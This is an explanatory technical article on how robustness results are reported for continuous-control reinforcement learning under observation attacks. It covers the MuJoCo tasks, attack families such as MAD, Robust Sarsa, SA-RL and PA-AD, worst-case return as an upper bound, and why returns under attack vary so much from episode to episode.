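# Reporting robustness results in continuous-control reinforcement learning: clean returns, attacked returns and the strongest attack

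## What do clean return and attacked return measure?

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward from an environment. In continuous control, the environment is usually a simulated robot, and each decision is a set of real numbers, such as the torque on every joint. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of agents that keep performing when something interferes with them. Much of this work deals with interference in what the agent observes. Tables in these papers usually give each training method's return without interference and its return under several attacks.

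At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which is a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds. A neural network, called the policy, turns the observation into an action. The simulator then moves the robot forward by a fraction of a second and issues a reward, which is a single number. An episode lasts until the robot falls or time runs out, and the return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. The clean return, which papers also call natural or nominal reward, is the average return when nothing interferes. The attacked return is the average return while an attacker alters the observations. Both figures describe one agent, meaning one trained policy from one training run. A training method produces a different agent each time it is run with a new random seed.

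### The robots and their rewards

The robots run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Researchers use them through a programming library, originally OpenAI Gym and now its successor, Gymnasium. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes the library as a common interface between environments and training algorithms. Four tasks recur in the tables, all of which require the robot to move forward. The rules below come from the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah* and *Ant* pages, which document the current version of each task.

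| Task | Body | Torques | Observed values | Reward per step | Main conditions for an early end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, in a plane | 3 | 11 | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | torso at 0.7 m or lower, or tilt of 0.2 rad |
| Walker2d | two legs, in a plane | 6 | 17 | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | torso outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilt of 1 rad |
| HalfCheetah | front and back leg, in a plane | 6 | 17 | v − 0.1‖a‖² | none |
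| Ant | four legs, in three dimensions | 8 | 105 | 1 + v − 0.5‖a‖² − contact cost | torso outside 0.2–1.0 m |

Here v is the forward speed in metres per second and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared action values, each of which lies between −1 and 1. The 1 is a bonus for each step on which the robot stays upright, which the documentation calls "healthy". The contact cost penalises hard impacts. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

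On Hopper, the torque penalty never exceeds 0.003 per step, so the return is almost equal to the number of steps survived plus the sum of the speeds at each step. A Hopper that stands still for a full episode gets a return of about 1,000, while one with a return of 3,700 over a full episode has averaged about 2.7 metres per second. Intermediate returns are therefore ambiguous, since a return of 1,000 could come from a robot that stood still throughout or from one that hopped at that speed and fell after about 270 steps.

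HalfCheetah gives no bonus for staying upright, and its episodes never end early. Standing still earns zero, and running backward earns a negative return. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured a clean return of 7,117 for a HalfCheetah agent with no special defence, and a return of −660 under their strongest attack, which made the robot run backward.

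The tasks have also changed. Ant had 111 observed values in the 2021 experiments and has 105 now. In Walker2d, the right foot used to have a friction of 0.9 and the left foot 1.9, but both now have 1.9. Returns from different versions are therefore only roughly comparable.

### What the attacker may do

The formal setting comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, transition probabilities $p$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The state-adversarial version adds a set $B(s)$ of permitted false observations for each state $s$, and an attacker $\nu$, a function that picks one of them. A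 single step then goes as follows:

1. The robot is in its true state $s$.
2. The attacker replaces the observation $s$ with $\nu(s)$, chosen from $B(s)$.
3. The agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\,|\,\nu(s))$, the policy's distribution over actions given the false observation.
4. The simulator computes the reward and the next state from the true $s$ and that action.

The attacker changes only the robot's observations, not its physical state. In the paper's example, a faulty GPS reading doesn't change where a car is, and the harm comes from steering by that reading.

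In the experiments, $B(s)$ is a small box around the true observation:

$$B(s)=\{\hat s : \|\hat s-s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

The norm in this formula is the largest change to any single value, so at every step the attacker may shift every observed value by up to ε, the perturbation budget. The budget applies to normalised observations, which usually means that the software has subtracted each value's mean and divided by its standard deviation. On that scale, a budget of 0.075 is 7.5% of a value's standard deviation. The usual budgets are 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. These have been standard since the 2021 paper, but exceptions are worth checking for. The earlier 2020 paper gave the attacker 0.2 on Ant.

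Write $\pi\circ\nu$ for the policy $\pi$ acting on the observations that $\nu$ supplies, $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, and $T$ for the number of steps before the episode ends. Then

$$\text{clean return: } J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big]$$

$$\text{attacked return: } J(\pi\circ\nu)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi\circ\nu}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big]$$

$$\text{worst-case return: } J(\pi\circ\nu^*(\pi))=\min_{\nu} J(\pi\circ\nu)$$

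where the minimum runs over all attackers that stay within the budget. The theoretical parts of these papers multiply $r_t$ by $\gamma^t$; the tables report the plain sum. Hopper's numbers make the difference obvious. At the common setting $\gamma=0.99$, a steady 3.7 points a step would add up to at most 370, and the published clean returns are around 3,700.

### The worst attacker depends on the agent

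The notation $\nu^*(\pi)$ includes $\pi$ because no single attacker is the worst for every agent. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in the 2020 paper. The policy that is best without interference earns nothing once an attacker shows it the wrong states. A policy that picks its actions at random earns less without an attacker, but the same attacker cannot hurt it because it ignores its observations. A column heading such as RS or SA-RL in a results table therefore names an attack family, which is a way of building attackers. Each agent in that column has usually faced an attacker built specifically for it.

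For one fixed agent, the search for $\nu^*(\pi)$ is itself an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Agent and simulator together become the environment, the perturbation becomes the action, and the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. In principle this problem has an exact solution. In practice, attackers for these robots are neural networks that may be far from optimal. In 2021 Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, called the worst-case return practically impossible to evaluate, because finding the worst perturbations is NP-hard (no known method solves such problems efficiently in general) and the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Experiments therefore try some number of attackers $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_k$, and all that follows is

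$$J(\pi\circ\nu^*(\pi))\;\le\;\min_{i} J(\pi\circ\nu_i)$$

Apart from sampling error, a published attacked return is an upper bound on the worst-case return. It can be high because the agent is robust or because the attacks were weak.

Theory also supplies a limit from the other side, though a very loose one. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct and restate a bound from the 2020 paper on the gap between clean and worst-case return, both discounted:

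$$J(\pi)-J(\pi\circ\nu^*(\pi))\;\le\;\frac{2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{TV}(s)\big]$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, in absolute value. $D_{TV}(s)$ measures how far the attack moves the agent's distribution over actions in state $s$, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front is 20,000 times $R_{\max}$. The discounted gap can never exceed 200 times $R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if the attack moves the distribution by less than 1% on average. The bound gives a reason to train policies whose actions barely change under small perturbations, but it is close to useless as an estimate of the worst-case return, which has to be estimated by experiment instead.

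An attacked return can also be higher than the clean return, because a weak attacker may happen to push the robot into a faster gait. The worst-case return cannot be higher, since an attacker can choose to change nothing.

A low attacked return, for its part, can have more than one cause. The obvious one is a neural network whose output jumps when its input moves slightly. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021 that a policy can be fragile with no neural network involved. Their agent crossed a small grid by an optimal route, and the attacker could only make it mistake its square for a neighbouring one. That was enough to drive the agent into a trap again and again. A controller that remembered its past observations got nearly the full reward against the same attacker. (Whether it would have held up against an attacker built for it is another matter.)

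Some papers use "robust reinforcement learning" for a different setting, in which the adversary alters the agent's actions, pushes the robot, or changes physical properties such as mass and friction. These interventions change the true dynamics, but the agent may still observe everything correctly. Returns from those experiments do not belong in the same comparison.

### The training methods

Most row labels in the later tables refer to variants of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. "Vanilla" PPO has no defence.

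- **SA-PPO**, from the 2020 paper, adds a penalty for how far the agent's actions can shift when the observation moves within the budget.
- **RADIAL**, from Oikarinen and colleagues, trains on a mixture of the ordinary loss and an upper bound on the loss under any permitted perturbation.
- **WocaR-RL**, from Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, estimates what each action would earn under the worst attack and steers the policy towards actions that score well on that estimate.
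- **ATLA**, from the 2021 paper, trains the agent and a learned attacker in alternation; PA-ATLA does so with a more advanced attacker.
- **RaC**, from Andam and colleagues, treats robustness as a constraint, and raises or lowers the weight of the robustness term during training according to whether the constraint holds.

A label such as "RADIAL + SA" means that the researchers added the SA-PPO penalty to another method.

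### Reading one row

The full results in the 2021 paper contain this row for SA-PPO on Walker2d, with a budget of 0.05:

| Natural | Critic | Random | MAD | Snooping | RS | "Optimal" | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4487 ± 61 | 4875 ± 30 | 4867 ± 39 | 3668 ± 1789 | 3928 ± 1661 | 3808 ± 138 | 2908 ± 1136 | 2908 |

The row describes one agent, the median of 21 that Zhang and colleagues trained with identical settings and ranked by their lowest return under four of the attacks. Figures with a ± give the mean and standard deviation of the agent's returns over 50 episodes.

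"Natural" is the clean return. The critic attack perturbs observations in the direction that a learned value function predicts is harmful, and the random attack adds uniform noise. This agent earned almost 400 points more under either attack than under none. MAD (maximal action difference) searches for the false observation that changes the agent's action the most. Under MAD, the average return drops by about 800 and the standard deviation rises to 1,789. Snooping runs the same search on an imitation of the agent, so it needs no access to the agent's own network.

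The entry for each of the last two attacks is the lowest average return across many trained attackers. Robust Sarsa (RS) trains its own value function to guide the perturbations, and its entry covers 30 such functions. The "optimal" attack trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, and its entry covers 100 to 200 attackers. The paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks because a trained network only approximates the true optimum. Later papers call this attack SA-RL.

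"Best attack" is the smallest attacked return in the row, 2,908. "Best" here means best for the attacker. Papers usually report this figure in their main table, and other papers use it for comparison. Vanilla PPO in the same table has almost the same clean return, 4,472, but a best-attack return of 1,086. SA-PPO's agent therefore keeps about 65% of its clean return under the strongest attack found, compared with about 24% for the undefended vanilla PPO agent.

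The attack used in this column varies from row to row. For the version of ATLA with memory (a recurrent network), RS produced the lowest Walker2d return, 3,219, and the "optimal" attack produced the next lowest, 3,463.

The September 2026 table by Andam and colleagues has the same layout with fewer columns. It lists nominal performance, performance under RS, SA-RL and PA-AD (a newer learned attack), and "worst across attacks", a clearer name for the earlier best-attack column. On Walker2d, again with a budget of 0.05, RaC-Radial scores 5,585 nominally, 4,849 under RS, 4,845 under SA-RL and 4,644 under PA-AD, so its worst score across attacks is 4,644. The last column gives the gain over the base method, here 4,101 points above plain RADIAL's 543.

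The difference between 4,644 and 2,908 does not measure five years of progress. The 2026 figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. They come from 2,328 attackers per agent, several times the number in 2021. Each 2026 row also reports the agent that did best under attack among the candidates tested in full, whereas the 2021 paper reported a median agent.

Other tables differ more from this format. The MuJoCo table by Oikarinen and colleagues uses only the MAD attack, and its columns give returns at attack budgets of 0, 0.0375, 0.075 and 0.15. The return of RADIAL's Walker2d agent falls from 5,252 at the zero budget to 5,108, 4,475 and 3,895 at the other three. The table's ± figures are standard errors, while the other tables give standard deviations. With 50 episodes, the standard error is about a seventh of the standard deviation.

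## How are the attacks built, and how much do they differ in strength?

The attack families share the perturbation budget ε but differ in how they choose the perturbation. Some use only the agent's next action, some use an estimate of future reward, and the strongest train a second neural network over many episodes. The average return of one undefended Ant agent ranges from above 5,000 to below −2,000, depending only on the attack.

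### Attacks that plan one step at a time

The simplest attack is random noise, which adds a uniformly random number between −ε and ε to every observed value and uses no information about the agent. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it as a baseline to check whether unstructured noise is enough to cause failures. The damage is usually modest, although the undefended Hopper agent that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2021 lost a third of its return.

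The critic attack uses an action-value function, $Q(s,a)$. This is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its own policy. Some training algorithms learn such a function alongside the policy and call it the critic. The attack starts from the true observation and takes $K$ small steps towards a false one:

$$\hat s^{\,k+1}=\text{proj}_{B(s)}\Big[\hat s^{\,k}-\eta\,\nabla_{\hat s^{\,k}}\,Q\big(s,\pi(\hat s^{\,k})\big)\Big]$$

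Here $\eta$ is the step size, and "proj" clips the result back into the permitted box. Each step moves the observation in the direction that makes the agent's resulting action worse, according to $Q$. The first argument of $Q$ stays at the true state $s$ because the robot is still in that state. An earlier version of the attack changed both arguments, but Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping the first one fixed works better.

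The quality of the critic limits the strength of the attack, and PPO doesn't train a suitable critic. It learns only $V(s)$, the value of being in a state. An attacker that minimises $V(\hat s)$ finds an observation that looks bad, such as that of a robot about to fall, but the agent's reaction to it may do little harm in the robot's actual state.

Maximal action difference (MAD) needs no critic. It maximises the change in the agent's action:

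$$\hat s=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)$$

In this formula, $\mu(s)$ is the policy's average action in state $s$, and $\Sigma$ describes how widely its actions scatter around that average. The search can't begin at $s$, because the difference and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the gradient steps.

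MAD ignores reward, so it can change an agent's actions greatly without harming its performance. In the 2020 experiments on Walker2d, the undefended agent averaged 4,620 without an attack, 4,469 under MAD and 914 under Robust Sarsa with the same budget. MAD is also a poor test of SA-PPO, because SA-PPO's training penalises the same quantity that MAD maximises. In the 2021 results, the SA-PPO agent on Ant scored 4,662 under MAD, more than its clean return of 4,292, but only 2,511 under SA-RL.

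*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which attacks like MAD cannot find the worst outcome. An agent crosses a grid with a reward of +1 on one square and a penalty of −1 on another. The best and worst routes share a square, and both leave it by moving right. An attack that always pushes the agent away from its preferred action discourages the move right, so it steers the agent away from the penalty as well as the reward.

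Robust Sarsa (RS) brings reward back in by training a new action-value function for the finished agent. (Sarsa is an older learning algorithm, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.) The attacker records the agent's behaviour and fits $Q$ by minimising

$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2$$

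The first sum pushes the value of an action towards the reward that follows plus the discounted value of the next action. The second sum penalises $Q$ for changing sharply when the action changes slightly, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Without it, $Q$ may have steep slopes that don't match anything in the simulator, and its gradient would then point the attack in useless directions. Once $Q$ is trained, RS follows its gradient exactly as the critic attack does.

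RS still plans only one step ahead. Its $Q$ describes what the agent earns if nothing interferes after the current action, but the attacker will interfere at every later step too.

### SA-RL and the route to the worst case

SA-RL removes this limitation by training the attacker with reinforcement learning, with the agent as part of its environment. As long as the agent's policy is fixed and has no memory, the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ when the attacker shows $\hat s$ is

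$$\hat p(s'\,|\,s,\hat s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\,|\,\hat s)\,p(s'\,|\,s,a)$$

This probability depends only on the current state and the attacker's choice, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. Under mild conditions, such a process has an optimal policy, which here is the strongest possible attacker.

Zhang and colleagues also showed in 2020 how to compute its effect. Start with any guess $V$ for the agent's value in each state under attack, and replace it repeatedly by

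$$(\mathcal{L}V)(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\,|\,\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\,|\,s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Each replacement multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 460 replacements reduce the error to at most 1% of its original size, and with further replacements the result converges to the exact worst-case value.

This works on a small grid. On a robot, the calculation would have to cover a continuous range of states, and even a crude table with ten levels for each of Hopper's 11 observed values would have 100 billion entries. The attacker also doesn't have the transition probabilities $p$. SA-RL therefore approximates the solution with a neural network and trial and error:

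1. The attacker's network reads the true state $s$ and outputs a perturbation $\Delta$.
2. The program clips $s+\Delta$ to the permitted box and passes it to the agent.
3. The agent acts, and the simulator returns a reward $r$ and the next state.
4. The attacker records $-r$ as its own reward.
5. After each batch of steps, PPO adjusts the attacker's network to make profitable perturbations more likely.

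The attacker never needs the agent's gradients. It only has to run the agent and observe the reward.

The guarantee doesn't hold for the approximation. A network of limited size may be unable to represent the best attacker, and PPO may converge to a mediocre strategy or run out of training steps before it finds a good one. If the agent has memory, the attacker's best choice also depends on what is stored in that memory. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker a memory too when they tested such agents. Even an exact solution would minimise the discounted return, whereas the tables report the undiscounted sum of rewards.

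The same attack can produce very different results when other researchers rerun it. Qiaoben and colleagues reran the attacks on the undefended agents that Zhang and colleagues had released. On Ant, SA-RL reduced the return to −493, compared with −872 in the original paper. On Hopper, SA-RL gave almost the same result (637 against 636), but RS left the agent with 2,808, whereas the original search had reduced its return to 794. The rerun used a slightly smaller attack budget on Hopper, 0.07 instead of 0.075, but this can hardly explain a gap of 2,000 points when SA-RL's result barely changed.

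The second comparison comes from the video game Pong, where the score runs from −21 to 21 and the observations are images. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) trained an SA-RL attacker and their own attacker, PA-AD, for the same number of steps and with the same tiny perturbation budget. The agent scored 20 under SA-RL, which made it look almost perfectly robust, but −21 under PA-AD. SA-RL had failed to learn because its perturbation has as many dimensions as the image has pixels.

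### PA-AD: a director and an actor

PA-AD stands for "policy adversarial actor director". It rests on the observation that a false reading can affect the robot only through the action it causes. Instead of searching over observations, the attacker can search over actions, of which there are far fewer dimensions: 8 instead of 111 on the older version of Ant, and 3 instead of 11 on Hopper. For continuous control, one step goes as follows:

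1. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, reads the true state and proposes a target action $\hat a$.
2. The actor, which is an optimisation routine and learns nothing, searches the box for the observation that brings the agent's action closest to the target: $\arg\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\pi(\hat s)-\hat a\|$.
3. The agent acts on that observation.
4. The director receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and learns from it which targets do the most damage.

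For finite problems, Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director working with an exact actor produces the strongest possible attacker. For agents that choose actions at random, the proof uses the set of all policies that an attacker could turn the agent's policy into within its budget. At least one of the most damaging policies lies on the outer edge of this set, so the director needs to learn only a direction, and the actor can push the policy as far in that direction as the budget allows.

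In practice, both parts of PA-AD are approximate. The director has the same training problems as SA-RL, though in a smaller space, and the actor may not find the best observation. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the actor's part as a single gradient step. PA-AD also needs access to the agent's network, which SA-RL does not.

Qiaoben and colleagues first train a separate "deceptive" policy to get the lowest return it can on the same robot. During the attack, they search for observations that make the agent imitate that policy. The deceptive policy takes little compute to train, but its training doesn't account for which actions the agent will produce within the perturbation budget. On the released agents, this attack produced lower returns than their own SA-RL runs on Ant (−841 against −493) and Hopper (112 against 637),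 but not on HalfCheetah (−315 against −658).

### The ladder on Ant

The table gives average returns for two undefended PPO agents on Ant, both with ε = 0.15. The 2021 agent comes from Zhang and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues added its PA-AD figure. The 2025 agent comes from *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*.

| Attack | 2021 agent | 2025 agent |
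|---|---|---|
| None | 5,687 | 5,381 |
| Random | 5,261 | 5,329 |
| Critic | 4,934 | 4,696 |
| MAD | 1,759 | 1,768 |
| RS | 268 | 1,097 |
| SA-RL | −872 | −1,398 |
| PA-AD | −2,580 | −3,107 |

The attacks rank in the same order in both columns. The 2021 agent would have kept 87% of its clean return in an evaluation that stopped at the critic attack, compared with 31% under MAD alone and 5% under RS.

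In the image sequences that Zhang and colleagues published for Ant and HalfCheetah, RS makes the robot fail and stop, which gives a small positive return, while SA-RL makes it run the wrong way, which gives a negative one. On HalfCheetah, the return alone is enough to show backward movement. The torque penalty can subtract at most 0.6 points a step under the documented rules, or 600 over an episode, so a return of −660 requires net movement backward. On Ant, the torque penalty can reach 4 points a step, so a robot that thrashed about on the spot could also end up at −872, and the images are better evidence that it ran the wrong way.

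One-step planning probably explains why RS stops the robot without reversing it. An action that topples the robot reduces all later rewards, so its $Q$ value is very low. An action that begins to turn the robot around lowers $Q$ only slightly, because an undisturbed agent would turn back. SA-RL and PA-AD train on episodes in which the interference continues, so they can learn that a small first turn helps the attack when more turns follow.

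The worst outcome also depends on the task. Hopper earns a bonus for each step it stays upright, so keeping it upright would help the attacker only if it moved backward faster than one metre per second. The obvious strategy is therefore to make it fall at once. In the 2025 table, an undefended Hopper has a return of 79 under SA-RL, which means it fell within about 79 steps unless it was drifting backward. On HalfCheetah, the attacker has all 1,000 steps to drive the robot the wrong way.

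### The order does not always hold

PA-AD is stronger than SA-RL on some tasks and weaker on others, and studies disagree about Hopper. When Sun and colleagues attacked undefended agents, PA-AD produced lower returns than SA-RL on Hopper (160 against 636), Walker2d (804 against 1,086) and Ant, while SA-RL produced lower returns on HalfCheetah (−660 against −356). The 2025 paper attacked the same kind of agent and found the same order on Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, but the reverse on Hopper, where returns were 79 under SA-RL and 823 under PA-AD.

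An attack's strength also depends on how the agent was trained. The strongest version of ATLA, which trains against SA-RL, scored 5,058 on HalfCheetah under SA-RL but only 2,576 under PA-AD. Sun and colleagues trained their own PA-ATLA agents against PA-AD, and on Hopper these agents scored higher under PA-AD (2,521) than under SA-RL (1,529). Testing an agent against the kind of attack used in its training can therefore overstate its robustness, and a ranking of training methods may change with the attack.

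The strongest attack also varies from agent to agent in recent tables. The 2025 paper tests five training methods on four tasks, for 20 agents in total. PA-AD gave the lowest return on ten of them, SA-RL on seven and RS on three, while random noise, the critic attack and MAD never gave the lowest. In the September 2026 table by Andam and colleagues, which covers eight training methods on three tasks, RS was strongest in 13 of the 24 rows, SA-RL in eight and PA-AD in three.

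In eight of the 24 rows, the returns under the three attack families were within 100 points of one another. The Hopper agent trained with RADIAL and the SA-PPO penalty, for example, scored 1,057, 1,054 and 1,054. Other rows had wide gaps, such as the RaC-Mono agent on Walker2d, which scored 3,108 under SA-RL, 2,667 under RS and 1,603 under PA-AD.

The 2026 table includes neither Ant nor any undefended agent, so it doesn't overturn the ranking of attacks on Ant. It does suggest that RS, the oldest and simplest of the three attacks, can be about as strong as the other two when researchers try enough settings. Andam and colleagues trained 432 RS attackers per agent, compared with 30 in 2021, and say they searched so widely because the attacks are sensitive to their settings. Part of the change may also come from the different agents, and the table doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

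Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present STAR, an attack that concentrates on the observed values that matter most and steers the agent towards states where it is vulnerable. In their motivating example, a four-wheeled robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The robot still reached its goal when the attack spread its perturbation evenly over the sensors, but it ran into hazards and never arrived when the same budget was concentrated on the front sensors. Concentrating the perturbation in this way helps only when the observed values share a budget, such as a limit on the perturbation's overall length. Under the standard box, each value has its own allowance of ε, so leaving one value alone frees nothing for the others.

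Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately weaken attacks used in training, because an agent that can get no reward under attack can't learn from it. They choose the direction and size of the perturbation separately, and limit the size so that a fraction α of the gap between the best normal return and the best return under the worst attack remains achievable. An attack limited in this way would be poor for estimating the worst case. *SEBA* (2025) extends attacks to continuous control from camera images, where most earlier attacks don't apply because they assume that observations are short lists of numbers.

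### Why an attacked return is only an upper estimate

The worst-case return is the minimum over all permitted attackers, so testing more of them can lower the estimate but never raise it. Failed attacks, however many, do not establish a lower bound on the worst-case return.

The overestimate can be very large. In 2021, the lowest return found for the SA-PPO agent on Ant, after a search over hundreds of attackers, was 2,511. The lowest for the strongest ATLA agent was 3,765. Sun and colleagues then applied PA-AD with the same budget and reported returns of −1,296 for the SA-PPO agent and 220 for the ATLA agent. The earlier figures had therefore overstated the worst-case returns by at least 3,800 and 3,500 points, and possibly by more, since an attack stronger than PA-AD may exist.

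Several attacks can produce similar returns and still miss an agent's worst case if they share a weakness, such as planning only one step ahead. The 2021 SA-PPO agent on HalfCheetah scored between 3,028 and 3,624 under all six attacks in the original paper, but PA-AD reduced its score to 2,512.

Only a proof could establish a minimum return under all permitted attacks. The mathematical tools behind SA-PPO can guarantee that no permitted perturbation changes an action by more than a certain amount, but this guarantee covers only a single decision. Over 1,000 steps, small changes in action can still add up and make the agent fall. Without a useful guarantee for the whole episode, a low attacked return is stronger evidence of fragility than a high one is of robustness, because the low return comes from an attack that worked.

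## Why do returns under attack vary so much from episode to episode?

An agent's returns vary widely under attack mainly because the same attacker succeeds in some episodes and fails in others. On Hopper and Walker2d, a fall ends the episode, so a robot that falls early may earn only a few hundred points, while one that completes the episode earns several thousand. Many published results fit this explanation, and recordings of individual episodes support it, though some agents' returns vary for other reasons. The robustness tables give only an average and a standard deviation for each agent and attack, so the numbers of falls and full episodes below are inferred from those two values.

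### How a tiny difference becomes a fall

Every episode starts slightly differently. According to the Farama Foundation's Hopper page, the simulator adds a random number between −0.005 and 0.005 to each starting position and velocity. This shifts the torso's height by at most 5 millimetres and each angle by at most 0.3 degrees.

Policies that draw their actions at random add further variation, but researchers can remove this at test time by always taking the average action. Even with deterministic policies, Andam and colleagues report a clean return of 2,276 ± 857 for their RaC-SA agent on Hopper. Random starts alone can apparently produce a large spread when the gait is fragile.

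Small differences shrink as a robot moves if its gait is stable and grow if it is unstable. If a difference grew by just 1% per step, a tilt of 0.005 radians would reach 0.2 radians, Hopper's limit, in about 370 steps. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on a robot's actions that simulates the robot several steps ahead but replans at every step, because such growth makes the simulated and actual trajectories drift apart.

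Feedback normally limits this drift. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compares robots that follow a fixed list of torques with robots controlled by a neural network that responds to observations. For the fixed lists, the relation between torques and return became more irregular as episodes grew from 1 to 20 seconds. Return varied much more smoothly with the networks. An attack on observations interferes with the information the network uses to correct errors, which may be why small perturbations can do so much harm.

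The rule that ends an episode can then turn a small difference in position into a large difference in return. An episode continues if the Hopper is tilted by 0.19 radians but ends if it is tilted by 0.21. A Hopper that earns 3.7 points a step loses about 3,000 points if it falls at step 200. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) describes how early endings also introduce discontinuities in training, on top of the irregularity from chaining thousands of simulation steps.

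### The spread of a two-outcome mixture

Suppose an attack has only two possible outcomes. With probability $p$ the agent survives the episode and gets a high return $H$, and otherwise it falls and gets a low return $L$. The average return is

$$m=L+p(H-L)$$

A surviving episode lies $(1-p)(H-L)$ above this average, and a failed one lies $p(H-L)$ below it. The variance is the average squared distance:

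$$s^2=p\,(1-p)^2(H-L)^2+(1-p)\,p^2(H-L)^2=p(1-p)(H-L)^2$$

The standard deviation is its square root:

$$s=(H-L)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

For a Hopper that gets 3,700 when it survives and 600 when it falls, the formula gives these values:

| Episodes survived | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 0 |
| 2% | 662 | 434 |
| 10% | 910 | 930 |
| 30% | 1,530 | 1,421 |
| 50% | 2,150 | 1,550 |
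| 90% | 3,390 | 930 |
| 100% | 3,700 | 0 |

The standard deviation is zero when the attack always succeeds or always fails, and it peaks at half the gap between $H$ and $L$ when the two outcomes are equally likely. If the agent survives one episode in 50, the standard deviation rises from 0 to 434. It is the same at 10% and 90% survival, so readers can't tell from a large standard deviation whether the agent usually falls or usually survives.

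Real episodes vary within each group too. If surviving episodes have a standard deviation of $\sigma_H$ and failed ones $\sigma_L$, the variance becomes

$$s^2=p(1-p)(H-L)^2+p\,\sigma_H^2+(1-p)\,\sigma_L^2$$

The first term dominates when the gap between the groups is much larger than the variation inside them and both outcomes occur reasonably often.

### Hopper: similar averages, different behaviour

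Three Hopper results in the 2021 table by Zhang and colleagues show the difference. Each result covers 50 episodes of one agent, so none of the spread comes from variation between training runs.

| Agent | Attack | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended PPO | SA-RL | 636 ± 9 |
| SA-PPO | RS | 1,130 ± 42 |
| SA-PPO | SA-RL | 1,076 ± 791 |

A Hopper at full speed earns nine points in two or three steps, so the undefended agent almost certainly fell at nearly the same moment in every episode. The attack was strong enough that the random starting state made no difference.

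SA-PPO's returns under RS were almost as consistent. The average could come from an early fall or from a robot standing nearly still, but the outcome was the same in every episode.

Under SA-RL, the same agent's average was only 54 points lower, but its standard deviation was almost 19 times as large. At least one of the 50 episodes must have returned more than 1,650, assuming that none was negative, because returns between 0 and 1,650 with this average can't vary so much. The two-outcome formula allows a more specific guess. Rearranging it gives

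$$L=m-\frac{s^2}{H-m},\qquad p=\frac{m-L}{H-L}$$

If surviving episodes earn the agent's clean return of 3,705, then $L$ is about 838 and $p$ is about 8%, or roughly four full episodes and 46 falls.

The attack might instead give the robot a constant 0.33% chance of falling at each step, which fits the results almost as well. Some episodes would end almost immediately, others would last for hundreds of steps, and about one in 28 would run to the end. At 3.7 points a step, this would produce the same average return and a standard deviation of about 970, though a sample of 50 episodes could easily have a standard deviation of 791. In both explanations the spread comes from differences in survival time, but only a list or histogram of the 50 returns could show whether they form two clusters or a continuous range. Chance falls cannot explain the result for SA-PPO under RS, because they would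 give a standard deviation of about 1,000 rather than 42.

The same mechanism seems to be at work in the 2026 table by Andam and colleagues, which combines interquartile means with standard deviations over 1,000 episodes. On Walker2d, their SA agent scores 6,129 without an attack and 401 ± 2,097 under SA-RL. The standard deviation can be five times the interquartile mean because the interquartile mean leaves out the highest quarter of the results. If about 16% of the episodes reach the clean return and the rest end near 400, the standard deviation matches the published one, and the interquartile mean includes only failures. The ordinary average would be about 1,300.

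RaC-Radial on the same robot scores 4,849 ± 2,002 under RS. Its spread is nearly the same, but here probably because about a fifth of the episodes failed and the interquartile mean left them out.

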